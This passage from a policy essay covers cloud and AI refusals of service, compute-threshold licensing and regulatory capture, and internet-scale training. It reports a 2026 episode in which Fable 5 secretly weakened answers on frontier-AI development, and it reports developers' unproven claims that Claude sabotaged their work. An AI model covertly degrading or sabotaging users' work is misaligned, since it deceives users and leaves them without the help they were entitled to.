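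The Pentagon could keep such a model out of its systems as easily as it excluded Claude, and with better reason. Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, but nobody could vet thousands of anonymous contributors. Any of them might try to sabotage the model, which is the kind of risk the 2018 law describes.

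## When cloud and AI companies refuse service

Cloud and AI companies can cut off a customer without a government order. Their contracts usually allow it, sometimes with no notice, and they have done it in several prominent cases since 2021. Most of those customers recovered within weeks because they needed ordinary hosting or email, which other companies sold. A company that needs a frontier model, or enough chips to train one, would have far fewer suppliers to choose from.

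### Eight refusals and what followed

These cases all drew public attention, so they make refusals look more controversial than they usually are. Hosting companies drop spammers and fraudsters every day, and hardly anyone objects.

| Refusal | Stated ground | Notice | Remedy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Parler, a social network (January 2021) | Parler failed to remove violent posts | About a day, after weeks of complaints | Parler sued; the judge declined to order service restored | Back online in about five weeks |
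| Hetzner and operators of the Solana blockchain (November 2022) | Terms of service ban crypto activity | A public reminder of the rule in August | Moving to another host | The network never stopped |
| Microsoft and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (2025, disputed) | US sanctions on the prosecutor | Unclear | No public legal challenge | The prosecutor moved to another email service |
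| Anthropic and Windsurf, a coding tool (June 2025) | Scarce compute, and a reported sale to OpenAI | Under five days | Negotiation | Full access after about six weeks, under a new owner |
| Microsoft and Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner (July 2025) | EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | Nayara sued in Delhi | About eight days |
| Anthropic and majority Chinese-owned companies (September 2025) | Legal and security risks | Little or none | None offered | Chinese models were available at once |
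| Microsoft and an Israeli military intelligence unit (September 2025) | Ban on mass surveillance of civilians | An inquiry of about six weeks came first | No public legal challenge | The unit had reportedly moved its data already |
| Anthropic and developers of competing models (June 2026) | Risk of speeding up less careful labs | None to the users affected | Public complaint | Limits became visible within days but stayed in force |

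Anthropic had the most obvious commercial interest in its refusals. It cut Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models while OpenAI was reportedly negotiating to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Parler alleged that Amazon had a similar motive, to protect Twitter, another Amazon customer, but the judge found very little evidence of that.

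The two sanctions cases are harder to classify. Because of EU sanctions, Microsoft cut off the Indian refiner Nayara, which is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, from its email and its own data. Nayara pointed out that neither US nor Indian law required Microsoft to do this. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had also canceled the email account of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, while Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court. Both statements can be true, since the court could have kept its service while Khan lost his. The dispute still lost Microsoft a customer, as the court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with an open-source alternative.

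Contracts and courts offered limited protection. Amazon's agreement gave customers 30 days to fix a breach before termination, and Parler sued on that basis. But another clause let Amazon suspend a customer immediately, and Parler couldn't persuade the judge that Amazon had broken the contract. Microsoft did restore Nayara's service about two days after Nayara sued, before the court had ruled, though the publicity may have mattered as much as the suit.

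### Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5

A customer who loses an account knows it, but in June 2026 Anthropic deliberately weakened some of Fable 5's answers without telling the people who received them.

Anthropic disclosed the policy in the model's system card, a 319-page document about its abilities and safety tests. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The policy applied to requests about developing frontier language models, including training software, infrastructure for distributed training, and AI chip design. Anthropic could rewrite the prompt before the model processed it, shift the model's internal activity with steering vectors, or adjust a small part of its weights. These new safeguards would "not be visible to the user," whereas Fable 5 openly passed risky questions about biology and cybersecurity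 to an older model.

Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. But the policy targeted people who might build a competing model, and it could have affected much of the working day for one of them.

People building decentralized AI had particular reason to worry, since distributed training was one of the listed subjects. WinBuzzer (2026) quoted Will Brown, research lead at Prime Intellect, who thought Anthropic was starting to "pull the ladder up behind them." Smaller developers worried too. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, described training custom search models for a small travel startup. If Claude gave bad advice about such a model, Ready couldn't know whether Claude was confused, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden rule had taken effect. Anthropic said the vast majority of coding work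 would be unaffected, but Ready had no way to check.

Anthropic's safety reason for the policy was that Claude might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though the company was unsure how severe this risk is (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). It also said that it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026). Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

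These reasons may well be sincere, but outsiders can't infer the motive from the policy, because a company that wanted only to protect its market would have chosen much the same targets. Howard, the fast.ai co-founder, objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research. He suggested that whichever lab has the top model should instead stop using it for that purpose, while everyone else may continue. He argued that the frontier then wouldn't advance, which is wrong because another lab could use the model to build a better one. He was right, though, that Anthropic's rule would tend to increase its own lead.

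The hidden limits lasted about two days. In an explanation reproduced in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that hiding the limits let it target them more narrowly and release the model sooner. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust would have taken more time. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

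Anthropic kept the restriction. In its apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, now answers flagged requests, and users get a notice. Developers who connect to the model through their own software get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic concedes in the revised system card that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision, so the visible version may flag more harmless requests. It is still a considerable improvement, because someone who gets a refusal can take the question to a competitor.

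The two days also damaged trust, and the reversal couldn't fully repair it. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that in November 2026 several developers accused Claude of ruining their machine-learning work. One compared an image model built with Claude, after 24,000 training steps, to one built with Google's Gemini, after 4,000, and had Gemini look for the damage in other projects. This comparison can't distinguish sabotage from ordinary bad code. An Anthropic employee replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work," and there is no good evidence that it was. But after June, customers had a new reason to doubt the denial.

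### Where a customer can go

Ordinary cloud customers have a choice of suppliers, though three of them hold most of the market. According to Synergy Research Group estimates reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon had 26% of the $168 billion market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a combined 61%. Oracle and Alibaba followed with 4% each. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three leaders' combined share at 63% a year earlier and 61% in 2023, so it has barely changed while the market has more than doubled.

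Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares. The sum for these figures is about 1,350, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines a market is highly concentrated only above 1,800. This helps explain why Parler could find a new host.

The cloud market is more concentrated in some countries than the worldwide average. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30 to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. Switching is hard because customers build their software around one company's databases and tools, and leaving means paying fees to move their data and retraining staff. The authority also found that Microsoft's software licensing made it harder for Amazon and Google to compete. It recommended considering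 special conduct rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether the EU's Digital Markets Act should apply to the two companies' cloud services, and expected to take about a year.

Some of the newer suppliers are also less independent than they look. Anthropic entered Synergy's ranking in 2026 with 2% of the market, but it rents its chips, so a customer who switched to it from Amazon might still be using Amazon's machines.

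A frontier lab would struggle to replace lost compute because it uses so much. Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it lost half of that, it would need to replace the equivalent of roughly 600,000 H100s, about as much as SpaceXAI's entire fleet. Nobody keeps that much spare capacity. Much of the lab's software would also need changes, because Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips work differently. None of the eight refusals stopped a lab from training a frontier model, so there is no record of how long a frontier lab would take to recover.

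Cloud companies' investments in the labs complicate this further. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The investors had obtained rights to a share of revenue or profits and, in some cases, consultation rights or some exclusivity. The labs had promised to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for the labs to switch cloud providers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about the labs.

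Such an investment makes an outright refusal less likely, since Amazon would lose a lot of money by cutting off Anthropic. A lab without a powerful investor is more vulnerable. When chips are scarce, a cloud company can serve its partner first, and the labs left waiting would struggle to prove that they had been refused service.

### When a refusal prevents harm

The Israeli case is the best argument for leaving companies some discretion. In August 2025, *The Guardian* and its partners reported that the intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and disabled some of the unit's services. People who fear an AI-powered surveillance state have reason to be glad that a supplier could refuse, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted it to drop its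 limits.

The refusal had a modest effect, because the unit had reportedly moved the data out within days of the article and planned to use Amazon instead. Refusals work better against people who need a particular model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned accounts that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using to attack about thirty organizations. The attackers could look for another model, but they lost the one they had built their operation around.

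It would be hard to write a rule that lets Microsoft refuse Unit 8200 but not Nayara, because in both cases the company chose not to serve a lawful customer. A rule could require notice, reasons and a quick appeal in both cases, with an exception for emergencies such as an attack in progress. Those requirements would have helped Nayara without forcing Microsoft to store Unit 8200's recordings.

### Distributed compute and the other remedies

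The Hetzner case comes closest to a test of decentralization. Solana's validators, the computers that confirm its transactions, belong to many independent operators, but about a thousand of them ran on servers rented from Hetzner. When the company blocked them, roughly a fifth of the network's voting power went offline. Solana kept running because it needs only two-thirds of that power to confirm transactions. Having many operators protected the network only because enough of them rented from other companies. If another host with 14% of the voting power had blocked its validators at the same time, the network would have halted.

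A distributed AI network would need the same variety among its hosting providers. It could then help a customer that several companies reject at once. Parler lost Amazon's hosting and its places in Apple's and Google's app stores within a few days, and a network with no central operator might have kept its site up.

In most of the other cases, distributed compute would not have replaced the lost service. Khan and Nayara needed email. Windsurf, the Chinese-owned companies and the developers Anthropic targeted in June 2026 wanted Claude, and more chips would not have given them its weights. They could turn to a competing lab or a downloadable model, or wait for a decentralized network to produce something as good. A network in which no provider can refuse a customer on behalf of the others would also be available to Unit 8200.

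Competition law fits the commercial refusals better, but it is often slow. American courts generally let even a dominant company choose its customers. European law is stricter. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google's refusal to let a car-charging app work with Android Auto could be an abuse of dominance, even though the app could survive without Android Auto. The app's developer had first asked Google in 2018. A startup that can't wait that long needs an interim order, which authorities can issue. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority told Meta to suspend terms that would have excluded rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp. In February 2026 the European Commission announced that it intended to impose similar interim measures.

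The AI policy writer Dean Ball warned that Anthropic's hidden limits were "the type of thing that could raise the eyebrows of antitrust enforcers," according to WinBuzzer. But Anthropic has strong competitors, so an enforcer might struggle to show that it was dominant. Consumer protection law, which punishes companies for misleading customers about what they are buying, might be a simpler basis for banning secretly degraded answers.

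Governments could also treat large cloud companies as common carriers, like railroads and telephone companies, which have to serve everyone on reasonable and equal terms. Konwinski compares AI to these industries, though he asks for a research commons rather than a duty to serve. Such a duty would suit rented chips fairly well. A regulator could forbid Amazon to favor labs it partly owns, and require it to publish how it allocates chips during shortages. The duty suits models less well, because a lab's decisions about what its model will and won't do are a large part of the product. The duty also wouldn't help Khan if the law itself forbids a company to serve him.

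A customer can also prepare to survive a sudden suspension by keeping copies with a second provider. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers switch and is due to abolish switching fees in January 2027, but it doesn't prevent a suspension.

Owning the hardware offers even more protection, and for small needs it isn't expensive. A startup like Ready's could run modest models on a few machines in its office. Parler's parent company bought a cloud hosting business in 2022, which protected the site from another cutoff like Amazon's but didn't make it profitable. The parent company sold Parler in 2023, and the buyer promptly took the site offline. Owning enough chips for frontier AI costs tens of billions of dollars, so the companies that can protect themselves this way are mostly the ones that others fear.

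## Whether licensing above a compute threshold protects the incumbents

Training a frontier model already costs more than most companies can afford. Howard and other critics of AI regulation fear that safety rules would add a legal barrier to the financial one, and that labs that had already cleared both would help decide who else could enter. A licensing system could work that way. But none of the main EU or US laws with compute thresholds requires a developer to get a license before training or releasing a model. Evidence on lobbying also suggests that the big labs have mostly wanted weaker rules.

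### Notification, published duties and permission

Critics often conflate three kinds of rule. A notification rule requires a developer to tell the government about a large training run or a dangerous discovery. A publication rule requires it to publish and follow a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. A permission rule forbids it to train or release a model until an official agrees. Only a permission rule lets an official keep a newcomer out by refusing or not answering.

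Lawmakers like to tie these rules to training compute because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends using compute to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP arbitrary and argues that such numbers are simplified proxies that may not track risk.

The main rules and proposals stood as follows in early December 2026:

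| Rule | Status | Who it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Biden signed it in October 2023; Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Notification, including safety test results |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025 | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, with a presumption of systemic risk | Notification, testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
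| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Much the same, plus a filed disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
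| FRONTIER Act | House bill from July 2026 | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for larger developers | Published framework and incident reports; licensed auditors for the very largest |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October 2026; Anthropic is revising it | Frontier labs | Outside evaluations; the government needs a court order to block a model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026 | Superintelligence and "advanced AI" | A ban on the first and a pause on the second |

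Biden's order was a notification rule. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, by a longtime sceptic of such thresholds, says the order was basically meant to get four big developers to talk to the government about their plans, and that a threshold was fine for that. The EU act goes further by letting the European Commission restrict or recall a model that turns out to be dangerous, but a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release one.

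The state laws rely mainly on publication. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch," and CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reports that legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Illinois later became the first state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

New York comes closest to requiring permission. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people, so it works as a registration. But the office that receives it decides what else it must contain. If the office required proof that a model was safe and rejected statements it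 found unconvincing, the system would be much more like licensing.

Congress has not passed any of the federal proposals. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One proposal from June would only require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would license only auditors, with an under secretary of commerce deciding who may audit the largest labs, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

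Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose the strictest rule. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would, according to its official summary, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had "clear rules and model review processes." If those reviews ended in approval or refusal, the agency would in effect be issuing licenses, starting from a pause that applied to everyone. In practice, the closest the United States came to licensing in 2026 was informal pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI over their new releases.

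China requires permission regardless of compute. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment, which covers political content, and register their service before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, so the requirement has not reserved the market for a few companies. But it has given the state a say in what hundreds of chatbots may discuss, which is closer to what decentralists fear most.

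### The cost of a license next to a $140 million run

An H100 on a well-run job performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the compute costs about $140 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments.

Paperwork is cheap by comparison. A 2021 study led by the think tank CEPS for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Even the upper figure is about a quarter of 1% of the cost of the run. Those rules are for ordinary high-risk products such as hiring software, and serious safety work on a frontier model surely costs more. But hiring 20 people for it at $400,000 each would cost $8 million, which is still less than 6% of the chip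 bill.

The $8 million is a greater burden on smaller developers. It is 1.6% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.016% for one that earns $50 billion. Still, a company that can raise $140 million for chips can probably raise $8 million more.

Waiting for a license could cost much more. Suppose a newcomer rents 50,000 chips, enough to finish the run in about 58 days, and the license arrives 30 days late. If the chips sit idle, the delay costs $72 million, nine times as much as the safety team. An established lab could use the chips to run its existing models, while a newcomer with no customers would have to pay rent on idle chips. Notification and publication rules don't impose this cost, because the developer can start without waiting for approval.

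Even without being corrupt, a licensing official would have reasons to favor familiar applicants. The official would face public questions after approving an unknown company's model that caused a disaster, but hardly anyone outside the company would notice if the official asked for another month of tests. The incumbents also have a track record that the official can check, and staff who can easily reach the official.

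Incumbents also have a head start on meeting the requirements. New York requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry consensus best practices," and the legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, that large companies may want lawmakers to codify what they already do, because competitors would then have to match it at no extra cost to the large companies. That may be fine if the practices are good, since a safety rule is meant to bring everyone up to the standard. The danger is that the standard suits only one way of building AI. New York's law, for example, asks large developers how they stop insiders and outsiders from modifying or transferring unreleased weights without authorization. That is a reasonable question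 for a company with its own data center, but a very awkward one for a network that sends the weights to strangers as part of training.

### A fixed threshold when compute gets cheaper

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP exempts almost everyone today, but it will exempt fewer developers each year. At the slower of the rates that Sastry and colleagues gave, chip performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years. If that rate holds, the $140 million run will cost about $35 million in five years and under $9 million in ten. By then the $8 million safety team would nearly double the cost of the project. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a developer can already reach it with about $14 million of compute.

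Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would cross these lines. They projected total spending on AI compute, estimated how much of it would go to training, and assumed that developers would keep dividing it among large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023:

| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% range |
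|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast counts models rather than companies, and one lab can release several a year. It also includes models that would never come under European or American law. But a regulator that planned for a handful of applicants could get dozens, and the queue would hurt newcomers most.

One remedy is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect that a law covering only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This protects small developers well, but the regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, and most labs don't publish that. As the largest run grows, the law also stops covering models that are as dangerous as they were before. Better algorithms add to this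 problem by making smaller models more capable. Hyperdimensional pointed out that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models small enough to run on a good laptop matched it on key benchmarks. If regulators keep raising the threshold to avoid burdening startups, they will therefore exempt increasingly capable models.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have used a cost threshold as well as a compute threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis of one version, a state regulator would have set the compute threshold from 2027, and the law would have covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million at market prices. The law would have stopped covering the training run in the example once a chip cost less than about $1.44 an hour.

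The laws that did pass in California and New York mostly solve the problem with a revenue test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators replaced New York's original compute-based definition of a large developer with California's test of more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP still has to report serious incidents and publish a few basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to write a safety framework or help pay for the regulator. The test oddly counts a lab with billions from investors and no product to sell as small, but it does keep a startup from coming under the expensive rules because of a cheap training run.

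The objection is stronger against the EU's rules, where the presumption of systemic risk depends on compute alone. The Commission can raise the threshold, so small developers there rely on it to do so in time.

### What Europe's data protection law did to competition

The best measurements of how a digital rule can favor big companies come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began enforcing in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, analytics and similar services. In the first week of enforcement, the websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so vendor concentration rose by 17%, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall effect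 faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

The effect on new products may have been larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, studies 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimates that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new apps.

These studies support the basic worry, but their findings don't transfer easily to compute thresholds. The GDPR applies to a two-person startup as well as to Google, whereas the AI laws impose their expensive duties only on a few very large developers. The comparison would be much closer if a threshold stayed fixed for ten years and had no revenue test. Any threshold could also favor licensed labs indirectly. A cautious hospital might prefer a licensed lab's model even where an exempt one was legal and just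 as good, much as websites kept the vendors they had heard of.

### What the labs have lobbied for

The best evidence that a leading lab wanted licensing is Sam Altman's request in May 2023 that the US Senate create an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. In between, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which didn't require a license. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill, then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and later endorsed SB 53. When New York considered the RAISE Act, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against one of the bill's sponsors.

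The rules also became weaker as they were finalized. New York's amendment narrowed the definition of a large developer and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Wei and colleagues studied capture more systematically through 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They define capture as a policy against the public interest that results from industry influence, which includes rules that are too weak. Most of the experts worried about weak rules. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant next to "billion-dollar training runs." The other said that AI companies had not yet commercialized their products and so weren't looking for ways to protect them. The leading labs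 now earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so that second reason is out of date.

Most of the experts also thought that American AI policy had not been captured so far, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. The number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how often capture happens, but the experts, who had watched the process closely, saw more pressure for weak rules than for rules that would shut out competitors.

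Later research suggests the same. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases. The most common kind involved narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation." Reporters write about what they notice, so the counts are a poor measure of influence, but a company that wanted a licensing board would be unlikely to argue that regulation is unnecessary.

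One way companies could capture regulators is by flooding them with technical evidence and so controlling what they know. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This counts against capture through public comments, but not against capture through private meetings, which the experts in Wei and colleagues' study considered among the most important channels of influence.

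Anthropic's leaked bill also looks more like an attempt to limit the government than to keep startups out. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that evaluators would need no license, so they would probably compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The bill would also override the California, New York and Illinois laws without letting the Commerce Department set its own standards. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state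 laws.

Hashim thinks the draft reflects the wishes of a company that the executive branch has mistreated and that now wants protection. If that is right, the bill is a response to the kind of abuse that decentralists warn about. Decentralists might even like the requirement for a court order, which would have made it harder to withdraw Fable 5 with a letter on a Friday afternoon. People who worry more about dangerous models see the same requirement as a serious weakness.

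The labs' opposition to these laws suggests that they don't expect to profit from them, but they might still try to influence a licensing agency once it existed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulatory structures instead of seeking new barriers to competition. A lab could fail to stop a licensing law in Congress, then spend the next decade making sure that the agency's tests suited its own models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why AI would be vulnerable to this. The technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources, so officials looking for expertise have to ask the companies they regulate.

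Accusations of capture can also serve private interests. Wei and colleagues question whether some are sincere, including those from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups.

### Who would hold the license for a shared run

If 500 people and organizations each contributed an equal share of a run of 10^26 FLOP, each would supply 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $280,000 worth of computing, which is far below any threshold. A rule applied to each contributor separately would miss the run. Hyperdimensional described the same weakness in proposals that would have made data centers identify customers whose computing exceeded a threshold. Anyone who wanted to stay anonymous could divide the work among enough data centers.

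New York's law deals with this better than one might expect. Any "person" who trained a frontier model or initiated the training counts as a developer, and "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert." If a startup organizes the run, the startup is the developer. If nobody does, the state could try to treat all 500 contributors as one developer. The law covers models developed even partly in the state, so a single machine in Brooklyn might be enough to bring the model under it. For now, being classed as a developer would have little effect on the group. Unless it had more than $500 million in revenue, it would have to make only the basic disclosures and incident reports, and the act's civil penalties are for large developers.

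Under a permission rule, someone would have to apply for a license. If the organizer held it, the organizer would be responsible for hundreds of contributors it may never have met, and the government could stop the run by revoking that one license. If every contributor needed a license, each would have to apply just to contribute $280,000 worth of computing, and the run might have to wait for the slowest application.

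Penalties would matter even more than paperwork. The Sanders and Casar bill threatens individuals who violate its bans and pauses with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with dissolution. A lab can pay lawyers to find out what the law allows, but few people would do that to lend a network a few graphics cards. A license requirement could therefore eliminate decentralized training even if well-funded startups stayed in business. Decentralists would say this protects the incumbents, while Barnett, who wants governments to be able to halt AI development, would probably say the rule was working as intended.

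## Whether training over the internet can rival the frontier labs

The largest model that independent contributors have trained over the public internet took roughly a thousandth of the compute of a frontier model. Researchers have largely worked around slow connections, which used to be the obvious reason for this gap, and the networks now mainly lack chips.

### How sites can train together over a slow connection

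When groups of chips in a data center train copies of one model on different data, they combine their results after every step, meaning every adjustment of the parameters. Over the internet this would take far too long. DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each site work alone most of the time. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
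2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for many steps without contacting the others. Site r ends up with the parameters θ_r.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved, Δ_r = θ − θ_r, and sends only this change.
4. An outer update averages the changes from all R sites and applies the average to the shared model: θ_new = θ − α × (Δ_1 + … + Δ_R) / R. The number α sets the size of the update. If it is 1, the new model is simply the average of all the copies. (DiLoCo also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds.)
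5. Every site switches to θ_new, and the next round begins.

Suppose the model has 10 billion parameters and the change to each one takes two bytes. A site then has to send 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds at 1 gigabit a second. If a training step takes five seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, they spend 97% of their time on the exchange. If they exchange changes after every 500 steps instead, they train for 2,500 seconds between exchanges, and the exchanges take only about 6% of the time.

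DiLoCo's developers found that waiting 500 steps between exchanges reduced the model's quality only slightly, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). But a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. At that speed the 20 gigabytes would take 44 minutes to upload, longer than the training itself, so people at home also have to send less data.

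*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which each site sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096. Each change sent took 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so the block shrank from 131,072 bits (at 32 bits per change) to 896, a reduction of about 146 times. The site kept a record of what it left out and added most of it to the next round's changes, so small changes that kept pointing the same way were eventually sent. With a model of 72 billion parameters, the exchange took 70 seconds on average after every 20 minutes of training.

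Letting the copies drift apart makes training less effective, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites an estimate that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same proportional effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a run in one data center to get the same result.

### What the networks have trained

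The table gives the main runs. Where the developers published no compute total, the figure is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. Lidin and colleagues used the same method to test every model that has an MMLU score in the table.

| Run | Size and data | Compute (FLOP) | Contributors | Open to anyone? | Result |
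|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect (2024) | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 machines with 112 H100s | No | 32.7% on MMLU |
| INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect (2025) | 32 billion parameters, further training of an existing model | No comparable figure | Over 800 machines | Yes | Apparently worse than the original model |
| Consilience, Nous Research (2025) | 40 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^23 | Approved participants | No | 24.2% on MMLU |
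| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI (March 2026) | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 5 × 10^23 | At least 70, up to 20 at a time | Yes | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis (June 2026) | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 3 × 10^22 | 330 machines, about 60 at a time, plus the company's own | Yes, through a gatekeeper | Training loss close to a data-center run |
| Orion-100B, Macrocosmos (2026) | 100 billion parameters, 1.1 billion tokens | 7 × 10^20 | 48 rented chips | No | Stopped after two days |

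Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these. It did slightly better on MMLU than Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers on almost twice as many tokens, and somewhat worse on tests of common sense. Developers had better training data by 2026 than Meta had in 2023, which probably accounts for some of Covenant-72B's success. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that training over the internet ruins a model. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought that users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026." Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the comparison, but Covenant-72B's closest rivals do date from that earlier period.

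The run was also tiny by the labs' standards. An average of about 17 participants contributed to each round, most with eight Nvidia B200 chips each. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues published imply about 160,000 tokens a second, roughly what 170 well-run H100s could process. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about ten thousand times as large.

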